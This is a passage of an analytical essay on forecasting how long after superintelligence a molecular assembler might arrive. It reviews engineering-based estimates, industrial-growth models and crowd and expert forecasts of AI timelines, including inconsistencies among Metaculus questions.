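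None of this would show the slow share for an assembler. To measure that, someone would have to record how AI-run chemistry laboratories spend their time. If designs improved a hundred times as fast but finished devices arrived only three times as fast, the slow share would be about a third, and an assembler with forty years of work left would take more than thirteen years.

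## Estimates built on the engineering a technology requires

Someone who wants to know how much of the work on an assembler is slow has to look at the engineering: what people or AIs would have to design, build and test, and in what order. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to do this for any technology:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and which machines they control.
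3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI's example of a concretely defined technology is an interstellar probe that can land in a new star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. A forecaster might assume that each AI can do any remote worker's job and needs one H100, an Nvidia chip, to run. The forecaster can then vary these assumptions, for instance by making the AIs a hundred times faster, to see which matter most to the estimate.

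### Three objections

Epoch AI says most earlier work on this question forecasts economic growth or borrows growth rates from biology. A forecast that world GDP will rise a hundredfold doesn't show whether anyone could build nanotechnology, and the fact that fruit flies can double their numbers in days is weak evidence about how fast machines could multiply. The only public study Epoch AI knows of that combines detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI is a design for solar power by the physicist Damon Binder.

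Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. Epoch AI replies that engineers described rockets and satellites decades in advance. It adds that its question is easier in some ways than an ordinary forecast, because it is mainly about whether a plausible route exists, given enough resources.

Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker than a superintelligence, which addresses another possible objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs needed thirty years, a superintelligence might need thirty years or one. The method can therefore give an upper bound on the delay, provided somebody sets the AIs to work on the problem, but it can't give a lower bound.

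### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out whether and how a future technology could be built. Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* lists Drexler's three rules for it: explore systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer.

The standard success is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation links a rocket's change in speed to the speed of its exhaust and to its mass before and after burning fuel:

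*change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)*

A rocket must reach about 11 km/s to escape the Earth. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of around 4.5 km/s, so the rocket needs a starting mass of about 12 kg for every kilogram that escapes, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of around 1 km/s, which raises the starting mass to about 60,000 kg per kilogram.

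Engineers did not yet have the tools and skills to build such a rocket. But they understood the physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, as Drexler explains in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009).

The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's argument. The first satellite to stay fixed in the sky above the equator came about 19 years after the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three of them to relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere. Neither man's calculations showed how long the wait would be. Germany developed the rocket as a wartime missile, which nobody could have predicted from the equations of motion.

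Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point and that the failures might give a much less favorable picture. Suppose engineers produced a hundred careful designs and people now remember two that worked. The success rate is 2% if those were the only successes, but 90% if people have forgotten 88 others. To measure the rate, someone would have to list every serious design from some period without looking at the outcomes, then count how many worked.

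In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a device is compatible with known physics than to show that people could plausibly build it, and give Drexler's nanotechnology as an example. They therefore assume that, in the long run, people can reproduce anything that exists in nature and automate any task that a person can perform.

### Replicating probes

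With those assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg ask whether humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In 1980, Robert Freitas had designed a self-copying machine that would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to reproduce. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tons as an upper limit and use 30 grams in their main calculation. They note that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

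The energy comes from a Dyson swarm made out of the planet Mercury. Automated machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space. Other machines take five years to turn that material into solar collectors, which send power back for more mining. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

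The completion date depends heavily on how long each round of growth takes, although Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter because exponential growth would complete the project in a few rounds. Their argument is fair if the question is whether the project is possible. On their figures, each square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material for about 130 more square kilometres every year, so the main constraint is the five-year wait for new collectors. By a rough calculation, shortening that wait to one year would cut the project to about a decade.

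The mass of the probe's cargo matters even more. Launching the 30-gram machines takes at most six hours of the swarm's output, while launching the 500-ton ones takes between about 750 and 11,400 years. The six-hour figure therefore depends on a tiny machine that nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to have AI and self-copying machines within "the next few millennia", so their calculation estimates how long the project would take once those exist and gives very little indication of how long the inventions would take.

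### A solar grid that doubles in two weeks

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses a method closer to Epoch AI's. He assumes abundant robot labour and asks how fast solar power could reproduce itself. His panels need to last only one year, rather than the 25 years of today's panels, because a fast-growing economy would soon replace them. They are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry power 1,000 km.

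This system repays the energy that went into it in 10.4 days. Today's panels take about a year. But somebody also has to build the factories, and in a fast-growing economy each factory has little time to repay its own cost. If λ is the growth rate per day, growth is fastest when:

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

Each new unit of the grid directly requires 10.4 days of output. The 154λ is the output required for that unit's share of the factories, which grows with λ because faster growth leaves the factories younger. Solving for λ gives growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in supply chains and factory construction lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Binder tries several designs, and their shortest doubling times stay between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of transport at every link in the chain.

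The design may not work as planned, because the battery's catalyst has to last a year and researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The panels would also use up known reserves of caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than six times the power the world uses now, though Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Energy is also only one industry. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains, and Binder finds their limits harder to calculate from physics.

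The two-week figure is a doubling time, not a delay after superintelligence. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" in the design but doesn't estimate how quickly AI would make them. A forecaster would have to add that development time, so even Epoch AI's best example leaves out much of what is needed to estimate the delay.

Binder sets aside atomically precise manufacturing, remarking only that it would face many of the same limits. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if the economy did everything locally.

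### The industrial explosion

Other estimates cover all of industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses 2017 US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another, and replaces human workers with robots and chips. Forethought also expects an industrial explosion, in three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots run factories without them, and finally machines build at the atomic scale.

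| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fully automated economy using 2017 methods (Binder) | About a year | Purchases between industries |
| Robots built with today's technology (Forethought) | About a year | Factory output and robot costs |
| Solar power with better technology (Binder) | 13–16 days | Energy and materials |
| Robots at the limits of technology (Forethought) | Days or weeks | Fruit flies and rats |

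In Forethought's first stage, better-directed workers might produce twice as much and better-run firms three times as much, and office workers who move to manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold increase in output, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

Forethought derives the one-year doubling time for robots in two ways. The first uses US manufacturers, which produce about half as much value in a year as their physical capital is worth. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought expects good AI management to cut by at least half. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would lengthen that time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour would bring it back to about one year.

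Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. As a rough timetable, if the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third one, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. Doublings take less than a week after about six years. They reach that speed after two years if the growth rate doubles every time the number of robots does, and after ten years if it doubles every fifth time.

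The limit of days or weeks is based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under 48 hours. Epoch AI's doubt about such comparisons applies here, because a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing a different organism.

Growth would start slowly because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

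How long an assembler would take depends partly on whether it needs this larger industry. Forethought places nanotechnology after robot factories, which could add years to the delay, but allows that AI might develop it earlier. A single laboratory machine would satisfy Manifold's question, and its builders would need specialised equipment more than millions of robots.

### AI that can sustain itself

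In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a different physical milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and keep growing if every human died. The AIs would need robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and to repair all of it.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will stop needing humans within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10%, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts count from today, so neither gives a delay after superintelligence.

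Much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones and that robots break down too often. He points to a delivery robot that worked well six years earlier but still wasn't in use everywhere. Cotra suspects the main problem is robots' lack of intelligence, which better AI would fix. She also sees a second route, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work to produce tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that smart enough AIs would probably find a way, but says it might take decades.

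Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks restarting production could take decades, because workers know things about particular machines that nobody wrote down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge, and that very capable AIs could relearn it by trial and error. Only her second reply applies to an assembler, because nobody has built one and so nobody has practical knowledge to pass on.

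### What an assembler still needs

This example applies Epoch AI's procedure to the assembler, as Manifold defines it, and assumes that a superintelligence has good laboratories, plenty of money and people or robots to carry out its instructions. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) divides the work into five milestones along the route that uses scanning probe microscopes, which have a tip fine enough to move single atoms. The first milestone is mechanosynthesis, in which mechanical force drives a chemical reaction at a chosen spot.

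| Milestone | Where it stands | What has to wait for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanosynthesis | Done with silicon in 2003 and carbon in 2026 | Preparing tips and surfaces, checking each placement |
| A three-dimensional structure | Early steps by 2024 | Finding an order of placements that works |
| A motor | None made this way by 2024 | Testing friction, wear and control |
| An assembler | A design of about 4 million atoms, not well understood | Correcting errors, building many different things |
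| An object large enough to see | Calculations only | Running vast numbers of machines together |

A superintelligence could do much, but not all, of the design work on computers. Exact quantum calculations for large structures require far too much computing power, so designers use approximations and have to check them against real materials.

Building the first machine could take a long time even with a perfect design. A single tip placing one atom per second would need 46 days to place 4 million atoms, and at one atom per minute it would need more than seven years. If one placement in a million went wrong and nobody could repair it, the chance of a flawless machine would be about 2%. Builders would have to correct errors as they went, use many tips at once, or start with something smaller, which is what Rintamaki expects.

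Testing is probably the main bottleneck. Manifold's median of eleven months allows 48 week-long rounds of building and testing, or twelve for each of the first four milestones. Robots could try thousands of variants in a round, but some rounds have to wait for the previous round's results. Two independent groups then have to validate the machine, which would take up some of the eleven months.

Copying the machine might be the fastest part. If a device of 4 million carbon atoms could copy itself, it would need about 64 doublings to reach a kilogram. Drexler calculated that mature production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and at that rate 64 doublings would take about a week. The delay in Manifold's question ends before this stage, but a forecast of when assemblers would change the economy has to include the copying time.

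### Drexler's route through proteins

Drexler originally planned to start with proteins, which already build complex structures in cells, and use them to make machines that position reactive molecules. Proteins proved very hard to design. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, have removed an obstacle that held up this route for forty years.

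Some of the work on an assembler may therefore be finished before superintelligence arrives, which would shorten the delay. In *MSEP*, an article about design software he supports, Drexler calls the path from today's protein engineering to self-assembled molecular 3D printers "clear in outline". He expects many routes from there to mass production, but acknowledges that nobody has described any in detail. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) notes that the stiff, densely bonded gears he has in mind exist only in simulations, because chemists can't yet make them.

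The protein route is promising, but at present it supports a forecast for the early machines much better than one for a general assembler, because nobody can estimate how long undescribed steps will take.

### Could it work at all?

Drexler (2013) bases his case in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* on familiar physics. Small devices can bind and position reactive molecules, and computer models of stiff structures show that factory-style systems could do this at high speed. Rintamaki finds that the mathematics in Drexler's *Nanosystems* mostly works, though the machines may be slower or weaker than calculated, and that very few experiments test it.

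The best-known critic, the chemist Richard Smalley, objected in 2001 that atoms would stick to the tool carrying them, and that there wasn't enough room for the ten or so atoms a tool would need to control a reaction. Drexler answered that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that about three atoms at the tip would be enough. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the argument, although public funding went to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology.

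The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham raised more practical problems. A microscope's tip can change shape during use, a molecule may stick to it permanently, and one tool has to locate another with atomic accuracy. He then tried mechanosynthesis on diamond, the material Drexler's supporters preferred. His group spent ten months on it, got only a few poor images of the surface and switched to silicon.

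Simulations had also shown how delicate the chemistry is. In one study, a germanium-tipped tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed in four out of five runs, though a later, more detailed study reported success every time. Two of these tools would also fuse if their tips touched.

Carbon has since become less of an obstacle. *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades* quotes a June 2026 paper on building carbon structures by mechanosynthesis with control over both position and chemistry. This may be the paper by Cowie and about 46 colleagues, including Freitas, that *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) lists. The result is strong evidence against Smalley's claim that such chemistry can't work, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a motor or a factory this way. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and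 Sato, 2024) describes scaling up from tiny structures as a huge barrier because it adds many more points of failure.

Some of the dispute comes from people discussing different machines. In notes on a conversation with Drexler, Open Philanthropy (2015) distinguishes the manufacturing described in his first book from the version in *Nanosystems*, and warns that people sometimes apply criticisms of one to the other. A forecaster has to check which machine a criticism is about before using it to estimate when, or whether, Manifold's assembler will arrive.

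### "Never" and "not yet"

If Smalley was right, a forecast should put its probability on "never". Moriarty's difficulties mostly lengthen the delay, since a superintelligence with better instruments might solve them one by one. A single experiment can change both the estimated chance that a technology is possible and the estimated delay. Suppose someone gives assemblers a 50% chance of being possible, the figure Ben Snodin used for advanced nanotechnology. Controlled carbon mechanosynthesis has to work if Drexler's designs do. If it had a 50% chance of working even if assemblers are impossible, the 2026 result raises the chance that they are possible to 67%. The result also leaves a superintelligence with one fewer task to complete.

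A technology that is possible to build may never be built. A review of Drexler's *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, which engineers could surely build with unlimited money and a few decades, but which nobody has a good enough reason to build. A superintelligence might likewise never build a general-purpose assembler if improved proteins or ordinary factories do everything people want from one.

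Exploratory engineering doesn't show how much work remains. Robin Hanson, who accepts most of Drexler's physics, warns in *My Critique Of Drexler* against assuming that a technology is near because it can be clearly envisioned. In 2013 he guessed that researchers had come 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology in 27 years, which left one to three centuries at the same pace. For the technology to arrive within eleven months of superintelligence, the steps that AI can't speed up could make up at most 2.3% of the work if forty years' worth remained, about 0.9% if a century's worth remained, and about 0.3% if three centuries' worth remained. Hanson's estimate is for a mature industry, so a single laboratory assembler should need less work, but nobody has published an estimate of how much less.

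## What crowds and expert surveys estimate

Only about ten traders have set the prices on Manifold's assembler question. Hundreds of people have forecast the earlier delay between weak AGI and superintelligence, and thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about what would follow human-level AI. These forecasts show how fast large groups expect change to come once AI reaches human level, though none of them is about assemblers.

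### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus opened its question on this delay in December 2021 and can keep it open until 2150. These are the community's forecasts since late 2024:

| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Chance of more than 50 years | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 10.7% | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.15 to 120 months | 12.1% | 320 |
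| October 2025 | 32.6 months | 9.46 to 135 months | | 332 |
| Mid-2026 | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 months | | 357 |

The October range comes from a few days after the median, which Metaculus by then put at 32.8 months.

The median fell by a third between November 2024 and mid-2026, but the change is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. All four medians lie well inside all four ranges. The ranges haven't narrowed in relative terms, since the top of the middle half was about 12 times the bottom in November 2024 and about 14 times by mid-2026. Metaculus forecasters now put a quarter of their probability on less than nine months and another quarter on almost ten years or more.

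The scale stops at 600 months (fifty years). Between November 2024 and July 2025, the median delay fell, but the probability beyond that point rose to 12.1%. Some of that probability may stand for "never". If all of it stands for very long delays instead, the average delay in July 2025 was at least eight years, more than three times the median. The 12.1% accounts for six of those eight years.

Meanwhile, the expected start of the delay, the arrival of weak AGI, shifted by only a month overall. The median Metaculus forecast was October 2027 in November 2024 and September 2027 in mid-2026, although it had been as late as April 2028 in between.

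### A contradiction about oracles

Metaculus also has an older question about the delay from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions but doesn't act on its own. The median was 19.7 months in December 2024, with 231 forecasts, and 19.1 months early in 2025. In October 2025 it rose from 21.2 to 22.4 months. A shorter delay makes sense, because an oracle needs fewer abilities than an AI that can do everything.

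If every superintelligence could answer questions as well as an oracle, the first oracle could not come later than the first superintelligence. Each percentile of the oracle forecast should therefore be at least as early as the same percentile of the superintelligence forecast. The medians fit this order, but in October 2025 the 75th percentile was 159 months for an oracle, according to Metaculus, and 135 months for superintelligence. The forecasts thus made superintelligence more likely than an oracle to arrive within twelve years.

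Different people answer the two questions, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But in early 2025 the oracle's 75th percentile had been 97.8 months, and only seven more people had forecast since then, so a few new or revised forecasts seem to have moved it by five years.

### The world five years after AGI

Metaculus began its series *Five Years After AGI* with a themed week in July 2024. The staff member who announced it in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* personally put the chance of doom at around 60%, but wanted people to think about the futures in which humanity survives. They advised readers to defer to the community on short-term geopolitical questions, and to examine forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to some long-term ones.

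Most questions in the series assume that AGI doesn't cause extinction. The exception, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), had a forecast of 2% in October 2025 (142 forecasters) and 1% in mid-2026 (168 forecasters). Both figures cover only the first five years after AGI, so they don't directly contradict a 60% chance of doom at any time. Forecasters also couldn't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

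The other forecasts vary enormously by technology:

| Five years after AGI | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Radical life extension is widely available | 35% (January 2025, 49 forecasters) | 65% (October 2025, 88) |
| Fusion supplies over 10% of the world's energy | 12% (early 2025, 35) | 20% (November 2025, 66) |
| Human mind uploading has happened | 1% (November 2025, 76) | 4.5% (mid-2026, 85) |
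| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 1% (December 2024, 37) | 0.3% (November 2025, 46) |

The forecast for life extension changed the most. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024) stood at 46% in September 2024 and fell to 35% by January 2025. The mean in January was 41.5%, so a minority of forecasters were much more optimistic than the rest. By October, the forecast had almost doubled.

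Mind uploading means copying a person's mind onto a computer. The seemingly large increase in will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) came with only nine additional forecasters. In December 2024, the middle half of the forecasts in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* ranged from 0.1% to 10%, so people who agreed that a swarm was unlikely could still differ by a factor of a hundred on its probability.

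The economic forecasts are less dramatic. In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for annual growth in world GDP was 7.4%, and the middle half of the 35 forecasts ranged from 3.4% to 11.6%. The median for US employment was 39.7% of the population, compared with about 60% today, but only 28 people had answered, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 17.7% to 55.6%.

### If AGI comes after 2030

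Most of these questions close on 1 January 2036, so AGI has to arrive by the start of 2031 for the five years to pass before they close. On Metaculus' harder AGI test, the median date in mid-2026 was November 2030, which implies a little over a 50% chance that AGI arrives in time. In October 2025, the median was June 2033 and the chance was under 40%. The series' introduction gives an end date of 2 January 2036 but no rule for what happens if AGI comes later.

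Metaculus could handle a late AGI in three ways, and each gives the forecasts a different meaning:

- If it moves the closing date, the forecasts cover every future in which AGI arrives.
- If it cancels the questions, forecasters should consider only futures with AGI by the end of 2030.
- If it answers "no", the forecasts include the chance that AGI is late. The 4.5% for mind uploading would then imply about a 9% chance once AGI has arrived in time.

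The life extension question doesn't close until 2086, so AGI could come as late as 2081. This could explain only a small part of the more than tenfold difference between the 65% for life extension and the 4.5% for mind uploading. With a 50% chance of AGI in time, answering "no" for the case where it doesn't arrive would at most halve a forecast.

When the expected date of AGI changes, some forecasts about the years after it should change too. Between March and mid-2026, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from August 2032 to November 2030. World population grows by about 70 million a year, so the forecast for population five years after AGI should have dropped by around 120 million. But that forecast was 8.79 billion with 41 forecasters in March, according to Longterm Wiki, and both figures were the same in mid-2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

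### Do the answers fit together?

Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. If GDP grew at 7.4% for five years, the world economy would be about 43% larger. The median forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) was 425,000 terawatt-hours a year in early 2025, well over twice what the world uses now, and it had barely changed by November. For both forecasts to be right, energy use would have to grow much faster than output, whereas it has usually grown more slowly. Data centres might reverse the pattern, but the 28 people who forecast energy may also have expected more growth than the 35 who forecast GDP.

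The fusion forecast would require an even bigger change. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024) puts the chance at 20%. A tenth of the world's annual energy use of 422,000 terawatt-hours is the output of about 4,800 one-gigawatt power stations running without a break. Forecasters who expect companies to build roughly that much fusion within five years presumably also expect robots to do most of the construction.

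Metaculus also asks, without an AGI condition, *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* The 150 people who answered gave a median of 2080, a 25% chance by March 2061 and a 32% chance that it happens after 2100. AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, so if fusion then has a 20% chance of following within five years, its overall chance by late 2041 is at least 15%. That would leave at most 10 percentage points for the next two decades. These numbers are possible, but forecasters would need a reason to think fusion would become less likely to succeed after its first few years with AGI's help.

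The longevity forecasts are even less consistent. In autumn 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) was May 2054. Another question had a later median, June 2062, even though it requires biological lifespans to increase by more than 0.75 years a year instead of a full year, which sounds easier. The wording might explain the difference, since the first question needs only one country to succeed. But half as many people answered the second question, and they may be more pessimistic.

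The forecasts for longevity also moved in opposite directions. In September 2025, Metaculus forecast longevity escape velocity for September 2050 and gave a 60% chance of life extension within five years of AGI. Within weeks, the forecast date for escape velocity was almost four years later, while the estimated chance of life extension had risen. The two questions had received three new forecasts in total.

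The strangest result is that forecasts about digital people seem inconsistent. In mid-2026, the median forecast of world GDP per person was $25,700 counting only biological humans and $23,800 counting digital people too. If total GDP is the same in both, these figures imply about 700 million digital people. But in November 2025, the median forecast for the number of digital people, if there are any, was 375,000. Only 17 or 18 people answered each GDP question, so the most likely explanation is that the two groups expected different levels of GDP.

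These inconsistencies matter most to someone who wants to combine the forecasts into a single picture of the future. One forecast can be reasonable even if another in the series is wrong, but the series can't provide a timetable in which, for example, fusion arrives first and then powers other technologies.

### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their definition includes physical tasks, so it is stricter in that respect than most definitions of superintelligence.

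Participants then supposed that such machines existed and considered what would happen afterwards. The median answers were the same in both years:

| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The first row shows that the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technology still wouldn't be advancing dramatically faster thirty years after machines could do everything better than people. In that case, most of the delay before a given technology arrived would come from something other than a shortage of intelligence.

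The researchers in the second row are much more cautious than Metaculus forecasters, who now give almost an even chance of superintelligence within two years of weak AGI. The researchers estimated the time from a much higher starting level of ability, which should leave less progress to make. But their target is also higher, since the Metaculus question counts an AI that only equals the best humans.

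Another question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher thought there was an "even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. This answer could be consistent with the 20% and 80% in the table if most of the acceleration came in the third, fourth and fifth years.

The wording of the questions greatly affected the estimates. In 2023, surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but for all occupations the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap. They note that participants considered four specific jobs before estimating when all occupations could be automated, and that only the question about tasks told them to assume no major disruption to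 science.

The researchers' answers also depended on whether they were asked for a probability or a number of years. Some gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within ten, twenty and fifty years, while others gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Machines that could do every task had a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years according to the first group, and within 17 years according to the second.

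Grace and colleagues didn't test this effect on questions about what follows human-level AI. If it were just as strong there, asking for probabilities within fixed windows would imply a median delay twice as long as asking for the delay directly. Someone who gave a median delay of five years when asked directly would give a 50% chance of arrival only for a ten-year window. The "Five Years After AGI" forecasts could therefore be too low relative to the Metaculus forecast for superintelligence, even if the same people had made both.

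These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022.

### The 2026 expert panel

LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than Metaculus' forecasters do. In spring 2026, their median forecast for the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists was 2050, if that happens this century. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

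All these dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus' harder test includes assembling a model car, but LEAP's experts expect their AGI about twenty years later than Metaculus forecasters expect an AI to pass that test.

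The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later LEAP survey on the benefits of AI, conducted in June and July 2026. The median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and to 85 if it is slow. A treatment that stopped most people's risk of death from rising with age would add centuries. So the typical LEAP expert doesn't expect most Americans to have such a treatment even seventy years after rapid progress, while the Metaculus forecast is a 65% chance of widely available radical life extension within five years of AGI. The two groups may have had very different treatments in mind.

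The experts also expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million after slow progress and about 2.5 million in 2023. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause many of the deaths. So a forecast of when a technology will be widely used can be decades later than a forecast of when it will exist.

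A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In LEAP's early surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How forecasters have done on AI

On questions about AI that have since been settled, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, most clearly in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

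Todd, a LEAP panelist, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

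LEAP's experts also forecast too little progress on METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability. In spring 2026, their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on a test of AI research tasks. They were somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and far too low on Cybench, a test of hacking (62% forecast, 82% actual).

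Forecasters therefore do not always underestimate AI. Todd thinks the main difficulty in early 2025 was judging whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He assumed progress would fall between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. This kind of error grows with the length of the forecast, which would explain why one-year forecasts held up better than forecasts for 2030 or 2054.

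Superforecasters did worst on AI, but in the 2022 tournament they were about as accurate overall as the subject experts on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The tournament had 172 questions, according to the institute, so most, including the long-term ones, are still open.

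This record is mostly about when AI will reach some level of ability, which affects the expected date of superintelligence. It doesn't by itself justify shortening every forecast delay after superintelligence. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in 2040 and an assembler in 2045. If they actually arrive in 2030 and 2038, both forecast dates were too late, but the forecast delay of five years was too short, because the actual delay was eight.

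Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect slow change outside AI itself, predicting that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Building an assembler requires faster AI research, where forecasters have been too cautious, but also laboratories, equipment and physical tests, where caution may be justified. If the physical work takes up most of the delay, even AI research twice as fast as forecasters expect would shorten the delay only a little.
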